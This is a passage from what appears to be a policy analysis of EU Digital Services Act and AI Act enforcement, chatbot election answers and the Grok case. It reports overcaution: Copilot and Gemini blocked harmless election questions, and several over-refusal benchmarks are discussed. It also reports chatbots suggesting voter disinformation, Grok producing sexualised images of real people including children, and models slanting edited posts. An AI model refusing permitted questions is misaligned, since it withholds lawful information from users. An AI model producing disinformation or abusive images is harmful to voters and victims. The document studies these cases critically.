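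Chapman (2026), in *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*, reads the July 2026 cases the same way. They included preliminary findings on Instagram's and Facebook's addictive design and on the safety of minors' TikTok accounts. He doubts that fines alone change much, since Google's parent company takes in about $1.3 billion a day. A duty to redesign a product could affect a company more.

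Two investigations could still lead to a decision about political speech. The Commission opened one into TikTok in December 2024, after Romania's annulled presidential election, and had published no findings on election risks by November 2026. The other, opened in December 2023, covers X's recommendation algorithms, and a related investigation covers X's chatbot Grok.

The Commission has not fined a company for restricting too much speech either. It came closest in October 2025, when it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it hard for users to contest a removal. Companies therefore still risk less by wrongly removing something than by tolerating illegal goods.

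### The American censorship charge

The Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee, chaired by Jim Jordan, has made the most detailed case against the Commission. It set out its argument in *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025) and added many more documents in *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026). The committee had ordered ten technology companies, including OpenAI, to hand over their communications with foreign governments. The majority argues that most platforms apply one set of rules worldwide, so European pressure on those rules also limits what Americans can say.

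Its best evidence is an internal TikTok summary from March 2024, in which staff described changes to the company's worldwide guidelines as "mainly related to compliance with the Digital Services Act (DSA)", on the advice of the legal team. The new rules covered "coded statements" that "normalize inequitable treatment", misinformation that undermines public trust, and media presented out of context. Some of the changes may have been meant to meet the DSA's requirement that companies explain their rules clearly. But the changes also placed new limits on speech, much of it lawful, and TikTok itself gave the DSA as the main reason for them.

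This supports the free-expression advocates' claim that companies respond to the duties by restricting speech. It is weaker evidence that the Commission demanded the restrictions, because a cautious legal department could have proposed them without being asked. The committee also quotes advice from a May 2025 Commission workshop that platforms should keep reviewing their "[global] community guidelines". The committee's staff added the bracketed word.

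Other documents concern direct contact between officials and companies. In 2023 Google staff wrote that they "[didn't] really have a choice" about joining the EU's supposedly voluntary initiatives on hate speech and disinformation. In December 2022 Commission officials asked YouTube, Twitter and TikTok to check an American documentary about vaccines and reply in writing. YouTube replied that it had removed the film. It may have been applying its own rules, but it acted after a public authority had flagged the film. This exchange took place before any platform had systemic risk duties, so it is evidence of how the Commission tends to deal with platforms, not of the effect of Articles 34 and 35.

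The committee also accuses the Commission of interfering in elections. According to Meta's notes of a March 2024 meeting, Prabhat Agarwal, who leads DSA enforcement, told platforms that if they departed from the Commission's election guidelines they would need "alternative measures that are equal or better". The committee presents this as proof that voluntary guidelines were secretly compulsory, but the Commission said much the same in public when it presented the guidelines later that month. The committee is right, however, that a company can't simply ignore advice from the authority that may fine it.

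Before Slovakia's 2023 election, TikTok instructed moderators to treat the sentence "There are only two genders" as hate speech. It acknowledged in the same instructions that some of the listed opinions were common in Slovak politics. The instructions show that TikTok restricted a political opinion, but not, by themselves, that the Commission had asked it to.

The best-known document is a public letter that Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the DSA, sent to Elon Musk in August 2024, before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X. Breton warned that American speech could spill over into the EU and that the Commission would "make full use" of its powers. The Commission distanced itself from the letter, Breton resigned the following month, and no case about the interview appears on the Commission's list. The letter was still a threat by a senior official over lawful political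 speech, and a company could reasonably take it seriously.

The US administration makes the same complaint. In December 2025 it barred Breton from entering the country. PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case* links the American complaints about censorship to tariff threats.

### Replies from Brussels and elsewhere

A Commission spokesman called the allegations "Pure nonsense. Completely unfounded", according to Thunder's *Republican House Judiciary Committee Report Documents Political Censorship in EU*, a post that sides with the committee. The Commission has also said that platforms have reversed nearly 50 million moderation decisions thanks to the DSA, according to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*. Those reversals benefit the people whose posts were restored, but the figure cannot settle the dispute because it leaves out posts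 that platforms removed or demoted under the DSA and never restored.

Other replies concern what the law requires. Jordan had written that the DSA requires platforms to have systematic processes for removing misleading content even when it is legal. EDMO's *US House Judiciary Chair Jim Jordan’s statement about DSA*, a fact check from an EU-funded network, rates this as false. EDMO is right about the law's wording, since Article 35 does not require companies to delete lawful posts. The House Judiciary Democrats' *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)* goes too far in the other direction by comparing the DSA with American laws against child abuse material and copyright infringement. That comparison leaves out the DSA's duties that cover lawful speech.

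*The US GOP's disinformation on Europe's Digital Rules* (2025), from the Brussels think tank EPC, calls the first House report a political tactic to keep platforms unregulated. That may be the motive for the report, but it does not address TikTok's internal summary.

The strongest reply concerns the X fine, which the committee called an obvious pretext for punishing a defender of free speech. Jackson and Szóka (2026) dispute this reading in *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 million X Decision*. Anyone can check it, because the committee released the full decision in January 2026. Fabbri found that outside researchers could reproduce most of the evidence, such as the waiting time for an advertising report. A regulator could still use real breaches as a pretext, but it would not need to measure waiting times in order to punish opinions.

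### What public decisions can show about informal pressure

If an official asks a platform about a film and the platform takes it down, the Commission has nothing left to investigate. The absence of speech cases is therefore what one would expect if officials left lawful speech alone, but also if companies usually gave in to informal pressure before a case began.

Companies do not always give way. Meta loosened its hate speech rules in 2025, and the Commission has not fined it for that. In Slovakia, the Commission flagged 63 accounts to TikTok, which banned 19 of them after its own checks. Particle News' *House Judiciary report says EU's DSA reaches beyond Europe* gives these figures in a summary of a French broadcaster's fact check, so they need confirmation. If they are right, TikTok did not ban about 70% of the accounts, but the Commission was pointing out individual accounts during an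 election campaign, which is quite different from regulating design.

Internal documents are better evidence of such contacts than public decisions are, but the House committee selected these from thousands to support a charge it had already made. Records of meetings where officials asked for nothing, or where a company refused, would be less useful to the committee. A fair test would need all the correspondence about a sample of rule changes, with dates, so researchers could see whether the request or the company's own plan came first.

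The Commission has made it difficult to test whether enforcement has targeted speech or product design. Fabbri notes that it presumes its case evidence, including its requests for information, is confidential, and doubts that business secrets justify this. In a letter to TikTok, the House Judiciary Committee (2026) accused the Commission of trying to hide its efforts from the public. The supply of documents from the United States may also end. Jordan will lead a smaller group of House Republicans after the November 2026 elections, and in *Will a New Congress Ease the Pressure on Europe's Digital Regulations?*, Jahangir and Jackson (2026) ask whether his campaign will continue.

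The documents show that officials took an interest in lawful speech and that at least one company tightened its worldwide rules because of the DSA, but how often this happened is unknown. The documents do not show that the DSA forces platforms to delete lawful political speech.

### The courts and the Commission's evaluation

The EU's courts have so far dealt mainly with who must follow the strictest rules. *Digital Services Act: summary and links* (Peers, 2026) lists the cases. The online shops Zalando and Amazon challenged the designations that subject them to those rules. Both lost in the EU's General Court and have appealed to the Court of Justice. The General Court rejected a similar challenge by Stripchat in October 2026, although the Commission had already withdrawn Stripchat's designation. Challenges by Pornhub, XNXX and XVideos are still pending. Amazon also won a delay in publishing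 its advertising archive, but the Court of Justice overturned it.

None of these judgments establishes what an adequate risk assessment contains or when a measure against lawful speech becomes disproportionate. The courts also have not clarified whether users can sue a platform for breaching the DSA. If users could, people who think a company restricts too much would no longer depend on the Commission to act. A first ruling on Articles 34 and 35 is more likely to come from a challenge to the AliExpress fine, but a judgment about counterfeit goods might offer little guidance on political speech.

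The Commission is also evaluating the DSA itself and plans to finish by November 2027. Its request for evidence, described in *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, runs from 4 December 2026 to 22 January 2027. The Commission asks whether the law covers the right services, how it fits with other legislation, and how it affects the EU's internal market. It also asks about particular provisions, including those on notices about illegal content, complaints, out-of-court settlement and codes of conduct.

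The announcement does not name the systemic risk duties among these provisions, though the list is not exhaustive. Critics could use the question about codes of conduct to raise the meetings that the House committee describes. The question about which services the law covers is a natural place to ask whether rules for platforms suit chatbots.

### From feeds to chatbots

Judging by these cases, the Commission would probably begin with ChatGPT's product features and the quality of OpenAI's assessment. The Temu decision suggests that OpenAI would need evidence about ChatGPT itself, not just general research on chatbots. The findings against Meta suggest that OpenAI could face similar findings if it identified the same risk year after year without reducing it. The Commission seems unlikely to order OpenAI to make ChatGPT refuse political questions.

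But a design order could change far more of what people read on a chatbot than on a platform. TikTok can reorder its feed and leave every video as it is. A chatbot has no stock of finished answers to reorder, so a change in how the model responds is often a change in what it says. Some of the remedies from the platform cases would transfer to a chatbot without this problem, and others would not:

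| Remedy for a platform | Possible equivalent for a chatbot | Does it change lawful answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks from scrolling | A reminder after a long conversation | No |
| Verifying advertisers | Verifying businesses that advertise in the chatbot | No |
| Fewer similar videos in a row | Steering the user away from a distressing subject | Yes |
| Detecting scam advertisements | Refusing to write texts that resemble a scam | Yes, if the filter is too broad |

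Suppose the Commission asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from drawing unhappy users into darker and darker conversations. It could describe this as a design measure, as in the TikTok case. OpenAI could comply by reminding users to take a break, or by training the model to change the subject whenever someone mentions despair. The second method would also affect a novelist writing about depression. A public decision that never mentions opinions could therefore still make a model avoid a lawful subject, and people could learn little from its wording about how often this happened.

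Informal pressure would be harder to detect too. If an official privately asked OpenAI to make ChatGPT more careful about a subject, the company could comply without changing any published rule. The House committee's subpoena to OpenAI is one of the few ways such a request could become public.

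## Evidence that safety measures change chatbot answers

In the spring of 2024, Microsoft and Google stopped their chatbots from answering questions about elections, including harmless ones such as whether voting is compulsory. The European Commission had just questioned both companies about AI and elections under the DSA. But journalists were also testing the chatbots, and Google had announced its own limits months earlier, so it is unclear whether the Commission's questions caused the change. The causes of most later changes in chatbots' answers are similarly uncertain.

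### How Microsoft and Google came to block election questions

In 2023 two nonprofits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, studied Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which later became Copilot. From 21 August to 2 October, they collected its answers to questions about the Swiss national election and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse (AlgorithmWatch, 2023). Local experts assessed the answers to more than 1,000 prompts. AI Forensics' *Prompting Elections* reports that a third of the answers contained factual errors, including wrong election dates and outdated candidates.

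On 14 March 2024, the Commission asked Bing, Google Search and six social platforms how they handled the risks of generative AI to elections. Later that month, it presented election guidelines recommending that AI answers rely on official sources where possible, and that companies warn users about errors and direct them to election authorities. The guidelines also call for safeguards against misleading AI content, but not for a general refusal to discuss elections.

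Around the same time, AI Forensics and the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur asked Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT for help with dirty campaigning. Romano, Stanusch and colleagues report in *Chatbots* that when asked how to keep Dutch voters at home, Copilot suggested spreading "deliberately incorrect information" through anonymous channels, with slogans such as "the EU wants to ban our cheese". After Nieuwsuur informed the companies, the answers changed. By late April, Gemini refused all ten test prompts and Copilot had stopped suggesting disinformation. Microsoft then blocked election prompts in general.

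Romano and colleagues credit both the journalists' investigations and the Commission's questions. The journalists' influence is easier to see, because the answers to the prompts they had complained about changed within weeks. Google, however, had planned to limit election answers before either. In December 2023 it announced that its chatbot, then called Bard, would answer fewer election questions ahead of the 2024 US election, and on 12 March 2024 it described similar limits for India. European pressure therefore did not give Google the idea, though it may have affected how soon Google applied the limits to the European Parliament election.

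The DSA is a more plausible cause in Microsoft's case. Copilot was part of a designated search engine, and on 17 May the Commission demanded internal documents about it that Microsoft had not supplied in its first reply. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) say only that Copilot's block began in May, so the block could have come before or after this second request.

### Refusals by chatbot, language and election

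In July 2024 Romano and colleagues measured the new blocks. They wrote 100 questions that citizens might ask, half about the European election and half about the US one, and translated them into nine other languages. They then asked Copilot each question twice in every language, using Dutch internet addresses, and collected 2,000 answers.

| Language of the question | Copilot refused: EU election | Copilot refused: US election |
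|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 96% |
| Polish | 80% | 68% |
| Italian | 74% | About half |
| French | 72% | 74% |
| Spanish | 58% | About half |
| German | 28% | 20% |
| All ten languages | 50% | 54% |

Small changes in wording also affected how often Copilot blocked questions. It blocked 81% of questions containing "European parliamentary" and 62% of otherwise identical questions containing "Euro".

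In a smaller test, Gemini refused 98 of 100 questions, while ChatGPT had no election block. ChatGPT wrongly answered that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory, when five do, and Gemini refused to answer that question. Both responses served voters badly, and a short answer with a link to the European Parliament's site would have been better.

Romano and colleagues treat Gemini's 98% as the best result because they think unreliable systems should avoid answering questions about elections. A free-expression advocate would see the same figure as over-refusal. Both views are defensible for the chatbots of 2024, but the case for blocking weakens as their answers improve.

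Copilot blocked prompts in English most often and treated the two elections about equally. If the DSA had been the main cause, the blocks would probably have been strictest for European elections and in European languages. This is only weak evidence against the law's influence, because Microsoft may have built its filter for English and extended it badly to other languages. The differences between chatbots don't match their legal duties either. Gemini refused far more often than Copilot, although Copilot was the only one clearly covered by the DSA's risk duties at the time.

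The blocks were in the apps, not the models. When the researchers gave ten campaign prompts to eleven Google and OpenAI models through developer access, none of the models refused any prompt, and five gave advice on discouraging Dutch voters. A company can remove such a filter as quickly as it adds one. About three months later, Stanusch and colleagues repeated 50 of the questions about the European election and found that Copilot's refusals had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. Bing's duties under the DSA had not changed, but the European election was over, so Microsoft may have relaxed a temporary measure.

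AlgorithmWatch tested chatbots on three German state elections in 2024 and reports that its work substantially improved Copilot's safeguards against false election information in German.

In *Inconsistent and Unreliable*, Democracy Reporting International, which recommends that chatbots not answer questions about the electoral process, tested six chatbots on German elections. Gemini and Copilot declined the questions. Among the others, ChatGPT Turbo and Grok did best, with two false or misleading answers each out of 30, while ChatGPT 4.0 had six. Blocking all 30 answers from ChatGPT Turbo or Grok would have prevented two bad answers and lost 28 acceptable ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a bad answer is compared with withholding an acceptable one, as in the toy calculation of when refusing does less harm.

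### Voting advice in 2025 and 2026

Chatbots now often give political advice. In an October 2025 test by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, they put the far-right PVV first in 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA first in 25%, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). The authority reports that one chatbot put one of these two parties first in more than 80% of cases. In an earlier European test, Democracy Reporting International found that chatbots mostly refused, gave generic advice or described the parties' positions, and rarely favoured one party.

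Young people are the most likely to be affected. In a Dutch survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of respondents aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to use AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and older.

In July 2024 Gemini would hardly discuss elections, but in the Hungarian test of March 2026 it matched voters to parties. It ranked Fidesz first in every run for the voter with Fidesz views, but ranked Tisza first in only 10% of runs for the voter with Tisza views. Google Search had full duties under the DSA throughout this period, though it is unsettled whether they extend to the separate Gemini app.

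Counting refusals is not enough, because in the Hungarian test a chatbot sometimes formally refused and then immediately gave detailed guidance. Liberties suspects that such a disclaimer makes the guidance more credible by signalling caution. In its full study, summarised in MLex's *ChatGPT, Gemini need stronger electoral prompt safeguards, EU campaigners say* (2026), the group asked for stronger safeguards and for the DSA to cover both chatbots as search engines.

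Specific legal rules do not always change answers either. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026) describes a study by the campaign group Ekō, in which Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok recommended candidates in breach of Brazilian electoral law. In Europe, AI Forensics' *Searching for Moderation* found that ChatGPT's search function linked to Russian state media banned in the EU. If companies fail to follow rules this clear, a general duty to reduce risks may affect answers less than its critics fear.

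### Accuracy without a block

American tests show that answers can change a lot for reasons unrelated to European law. In autumn 2025, States United found factual errors in 6.9% of answers from Google's AI search and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. In early 2026 it found none in its sample, although many answers were incomplete. The first round covered six states and the second covered three, so the results are not fully comparable. The improvement did not come from refusing to answer, and the most likely explanation is better models or better web searches.

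Around 2 February 2026, in the middle of the second round, Google began replacing its written election summaries with lists of links. The summaries had averaged about 225 words and often mentioned the state's official election site. The new format had a nine-word introduction and never recommended the official site, though it averaged 9.6 links, up from 3.7. Spot checks suggested that Google still wrote summaries for other subjects.

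This restriction affected American users, so the DSA is an unlikely cause. When States United asked Google's AI for the reason, the answer included accuracy, publishers' concerns and making money from AI search. A chatbot's answer is poor evidence of its maker's motives, but each of these is plausible.

Other tests found many more errors, partly because they counted different things:

- In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, collected 2,400 answers from six models about voting in ten US states. Of the answers to ordinary questions in English, 12% were outdated or wrong and another 16% were incomplete or unclear.
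- In October 2026, a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 14% of answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, as NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.
- Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).
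- A review of 3,000 voter guides written by AI found error rates of up to 48%, as reported by Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*.

Anthropic objected that part of the October test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web version. The same problem could affect the June test, which used developer access for five of its six models. A model can behave very differently through developer access than in the app, as Gemini did in the 2024 results.

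De la Fuente and colleagues also show that whether a chatbot should hedge depends on the question. When they asked leading questions based on false or misleading claims about elections, Gemini gave an ambiguous answer 18% of the time and Meta's Muse Spark 22%, while the other models mostly corrected the claim clearly. But on voting rules the models were often too certain. All six stated in English or Spanish that a wrong or missing date on the envelope could void a Pennsylvania mail ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. A warning that the rule had changed recently would have made the answer more useful, but someone who simply counted hedges would treat it as a fault.

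### Refusals on lawful but contested subjects

Studies of refusals on topics other than elections mostly show a decline. In early 2024, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama found that chatbots refused about 40% of 140 prompts on controversial subjects, and they later used this as the baseline for a comparison with 2025 models. Meta reported in April 2025 that its Llama 4 models refused less than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. The AI Act's duties for model providers are too recent to explain the high refusal rate of early 2024.

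Benchmarks for over-refusal mainly test whether a model mistakes harmless questions for dangerous ones. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) has 250 safe prompts, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 with its standard instructions fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, while GPT-4 refused about 6%. OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024) has 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but are not. Models that rejected a larger share of toxic prompts also tended to reject more of the harmless ones.

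Newer models do much better on tests of this kind. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 refused 0.07% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.45% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. But a model could pass all these tests and still avoid arguing against immigration, because hardly any of the prompts ask for a political argument.

AI companies have developed separate tests for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It scored answers for five faults, including covering only one side, expressing political opinions as the model's own, and refusing to answer. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors.

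Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models on 1,350 pairs of requests that took opposite sides of an issue, and a Claude model compared the two answers in each pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated both sides alike in 94% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of the requests and Llama 4 refused 9%. Llama 4's refusal rate is much higher here than in Meta's own results, which shows how much the rate depends on the prompts and on who counts the refusals. All these models are now old, and each company reported its progress on a test it had designed itself.

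### The American policy on "unbiased" AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models designed to give truthful and ideologically neutral answers. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write these principles into their contracts. The order does not cover the chatbots the public uses, but a company that sells to the government may find it easier to train one model for everyone.

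OpenAI and Anthropic published their bias tests within four months of the order, which suggests that it influenced at least the timing. It is less clear whether the order changed the models. Anthropic says it has trained Claude for political even-handedness since early 2024, OpenAI added similar goals to its rules for model behaviour in February 2025, and Meta reported fewer refusals in April. The political climate in Washington had already changed by then, so some of these changes may still have been a response to the new administration.

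American policy can push models to answer more, but it can also make their answers vaguer. A company could meet a demand for neutrality by making its model give both sides of every question and never reach a conclusion. Someone who asked whether a disputed claim was true might then get a vaguer answer, and could easily blame the European laws by mistake.

Training data is another possible cause, as in the Oversight Board's test of protest flyers. Fortune (2026) describes a separate study by American university researchers, which found that government influence over material in other languages can reach American models through their training data. In that case, an answer changes without the company adopting any safety measure.

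### What a model can do to people's opinions

Chatbots have some influence on people, at least when instructed to persuade, and restrictions on political answers would be hard to defend if they had none. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training raised the models' persuasiveness by up to 51% and different instructions by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In experiments by Lin and colleagues (2025), a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

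Those chatbots were told to persuade, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary answers. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* tested something closer to everyday use. Nine models drafted or improved social media posts on 13 contested subjects, with instructions to keep the original meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in the posts, mostly in the same direction across companies. Google's Gemma 3, for instance, made posts more favourable to every subject tested except atheism.

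The paper then models how such small shifts could add up. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In the simplest version, the AI changes an opinion x into

f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν

where ν is the opinion towards which the AI pulls and m is the share of the original opinion that survives. People read each other's edited posts and adjust their views, but keep some weight λ on what they first thought.

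Suppose everyone starts at 0.4, the AI pulls towards 0.8, m is 0.9 and λ is 0.2. A single edit moves a post from 0.4 to 0.44. If people keep reading edited posts, their opinions settle at

(0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.51

which is nearly three times the shift from one edit. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that AI edits every post. The paper's simulations with real network data relax that assumption and also find that a bias can grow as it spreads.

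*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* also reports that Grok's "Explain this post" feature on X gave supporting context more often to posts against abortion than to posts in favour of abortion rights. The paper traces this bias to one guideline in the instructions X had published. A single guideline written by the company can therefore bias political answers, and outsiders can find it if they have the instructions.

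Influence can also benefit voters. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports an experiment with 2,474 people in California and Texas, in which users of an AI voter guide based on nonpartisan data were more willing to vote and chose candidates closer to their own views. The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* presents a British study by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), which found that people gained about as much political knowledge from chatbots as from searching the web. Refusing to answer would also have prevented these benefits. The evidence supports checking models for hidden slants more than it supports refusing political questions.

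### How to isolate the effect of the law

None of these studies compares the answers that people inside and outside the EU receive before and after a legal duty begins. ChatGPT's coming duties under the DSA offer a chance to do so. A good study could work like this:

1. Researchers write several hundred lawful political questions, along with control questions on subjects such as cooking.
2. They ask ChatGPT the same questions in the same language from inside and outside the EU, for example in German from Germany and Switzerland.
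3. They repeat this many times before and after the duties begin, using fresh accounts and the ordinary app.
4. They put the same questions to a chatbot that has no duties under the DSA.
5. Reviewers who do not know the date or place of an answer record refusals, warnings, missing arguments and errors.

Suppose ChatGPT evades 4% of the political questions in both places at first. Afterwards it evades 7% in the EU and 5% outside. The estimated effect of the law is

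(7 − 4) − (5 − 4) = 2 percentage points

because the one-point rise outside the EU probably came from something else, such as a new model. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, the researchers would need about 3,700 answers for each place and period, or roughly 15,000 in all. They would need more if they asked the same questions repeatedly, since answers to one question tend to resemble each other.

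OpenAI has known since the designation on 31 August 2026 that the duties were coming and may already have changed the product, so the best baseline would date from before that day. AI Forensics has published the data from its 2024 test, described in *Chatbots*. Researchers could reuse its questions, but the old answers come from much weaker models. De la Fuente and colleagues offer other researchers their data from June 2026. Those answers are recent enough, but they concern American elections and mostly did not come through the apps.

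A more serious difficulty is that OpenAI may make the same change everywhere, as TikTok did when it tightened its worldwide rules because of the DSA. Refusals would then rise equally in Germany and Switzerland, and the calculation would show no effect even though the law had caused the change. Comparing ChatGPT with the chatbot that has no DSA duties would help. If only ChatGPT changed, and it changed in both countries just as the duties began, the researchers could reasonably suspect the law. But anything else OpenAI did that month could also explain the change, so they would also want the company's dated records of each change.

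The AI Act is harder to test in this way. Its duties apply to the model itself, and companies usually offer much the same model worldwide, so there may be no unaffected users for comparison. Researchers could compare newer models with those on the market before 2 August 2025, which have until August 2027 to comply. But older models tend to refuse more harmless questions anyway, so a simple comparison could make the law appear to have reduced refusals.

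## AI models inside regulated platforms and search engines

Several companies run their own AI model inside a service that the DSA covers. Google's model writes summaries above its search results, X offers the chatbot Grok, and OpenAI will be in the same position when ChatGPT's extra DSA duties begin. The DSA and the AI Act may both apply to a single answer from such a service.

### How the two laws overlap

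Recitals 118 to 120 of the AI Act address its overlap with the Digital Services Act (DSA). According to *Recital 118*, Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, the DSA's risk rules apply to a model that is part of a designated service, and the matching duties in the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless there are significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover. If OpenAI assessed under the DSA how ChatGPT could mislead voters, and took suitable measures, it would normally not have to prove this again under the AI Act.

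The presumption is limited because a recital cannot cancel the duties in Article 55, and this one covers a model only to the extent that it is part of the service. OpenAI also sells access to its models to other firms, and the AI Office would learn little about those firms' products from a report on ChatGPT. It is also unclear how the presumption applies when a platform buys its model from another company, because the platform writes the DSA report but the model's provider has the duties under the AI Act.

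The exception is also hard to apply, because help with biological weapons probably counts as a DSA risk. Read literally, the recital could therefore let a company submit a yearly report on its search engine instead of testing a dangerous model before release. The AI Office is unlikely to accept this, and a company that signed the Code of Practice has promised to run the tests anyway.

The presumption is probably an advantage for lawful political answers, because only the DSA requires companies to consider freedom of expression when they choose a measure. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, suggests a sensible division of work, with the AI Act covering the risks of the model and the DSA covering how people use the service. He adds that the boundary between the two laws still has to be settled in practice.

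According to Recital 119 of the AI Act, a chatbot can be a search engine. Recital 120 connects the Act's rules on marking AI-generated content with the DSA, because such marks can help platforms reduce election disinformation. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) explains that providers must make AI-generated text, images, audio and video detectable by machines. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. These marks restrict speech very little because they don't change the content.

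### Grok and X's missing assessment

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get Grok to sexualise a photograph of a real person with a short text request. Some of the people were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse that Grok generated and that spread on X. The Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommendation algorithms on 26 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

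X had published three yearly risk reports by then or soon after, and none of them mentioned Grok. Vergnolle examines the legal and technical ties between the platform and the chatbot, which X's users can reach in more than one form. She concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", and that X had to assess it in either case. A tool that lets anyone on a very large platform alter a stranger's photograph also seems to clearly require an assessment before launch.

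The reports did discuss child abuse material in general. X called it a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item". Its section on protecting minors dealt mostly with age checks and children's access to the platform. Vergnolle also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A separate estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year.

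In its 2026 report, X acknowledged that AI features can make fake intimate images cheaper to produce. Scott and Jahangir found that the report still discussed these images mostly as something made elsewhere.

The Grok case is evidence that vague duties and large fines don't always make companies too careful. X had the same duties as Google and Meta and still offered a tool with weak safeguards. The case is weaker evidence about political answers, because much of the material involved was illegal and Grok's makers advertised its looser limits.

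Vergnolle fears that if the Commission cannot enforce the DSA in this case, it will also fail to enforce it against disputed harms such as disinformation. Weak enforcement, which critics of the DSA might welcome, would also undermine the law's requirement to assess the loss of lawful speech, because a company that can leave a whole chatbot out of its risk assessment can also leave out the chatbot's refusals.

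### The ban on nudification tools

EU lawmakers acted without waiting for the investigation to end. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Commission had not proposed the ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it came from the Council, which added it to its negotiating position in March 2026, and from the European Parliament, which wanted a similar rule.

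The ban applies outright to apps that exist to undress people in images without their consent. A general image tool such as Grok breaks the law only if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists suitable safeguards, including filters, limits on use and "refusal training". EU lawmakers openly recommend that a model refuse, but they also describe in detail what it should refuse to make.

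That description is narrow, covering only realistic images of identifiable people that show their intimate parts or explicit sexual activity without their explicit consent. Cartoons, many artistic nudes, medical images made with consent and apps for trying on clothes remain lawful. A caricature of a naked politician is therefore allowed, but a realistic fake is not, even as satire. The lawmakers recognised that this limits freedom of expression and called the limit justified.

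Unlike a risk assessment, the ban covers small websites with far fewer than 45 million users, as well as people who use an AI system to make such images. Providers also can't avoid the ban by rating the danger "low". But a risk assessment can identify a danger before lawmakers know about it, and can cover how a platform's algorithm spreads the images. A good assessment of Grok could have prevented harm that occurred about a year before the ban took effect.

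For intimate images, the ban is probably less dangerous to lawful speech than a broad duty to reduce risk, because the legislature has already decided what is bad for society and companies do not have to. Providers may still block too much, because the AI Act reserves its highest fines for banned practices, up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, and a filter cannot easily tell whether the person in a picture agreed. An image tool might refuse a lawful request from a breast cancer charity, for example. But the error would affect nude images and would not spread to arguments about immigration or rent.

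For elections, however, a risk assessment that counts lost answers would be much safer for speech than a ban. Nobody can list misleading political answers the way this law lists body parts, so a ban would have to use words such as "distorted" or "unbalanced". It would also leave companies no room to choose a milder measure.

One day after the EU's ban on AI nudification tools took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

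### Is ChatGPT a search engine?

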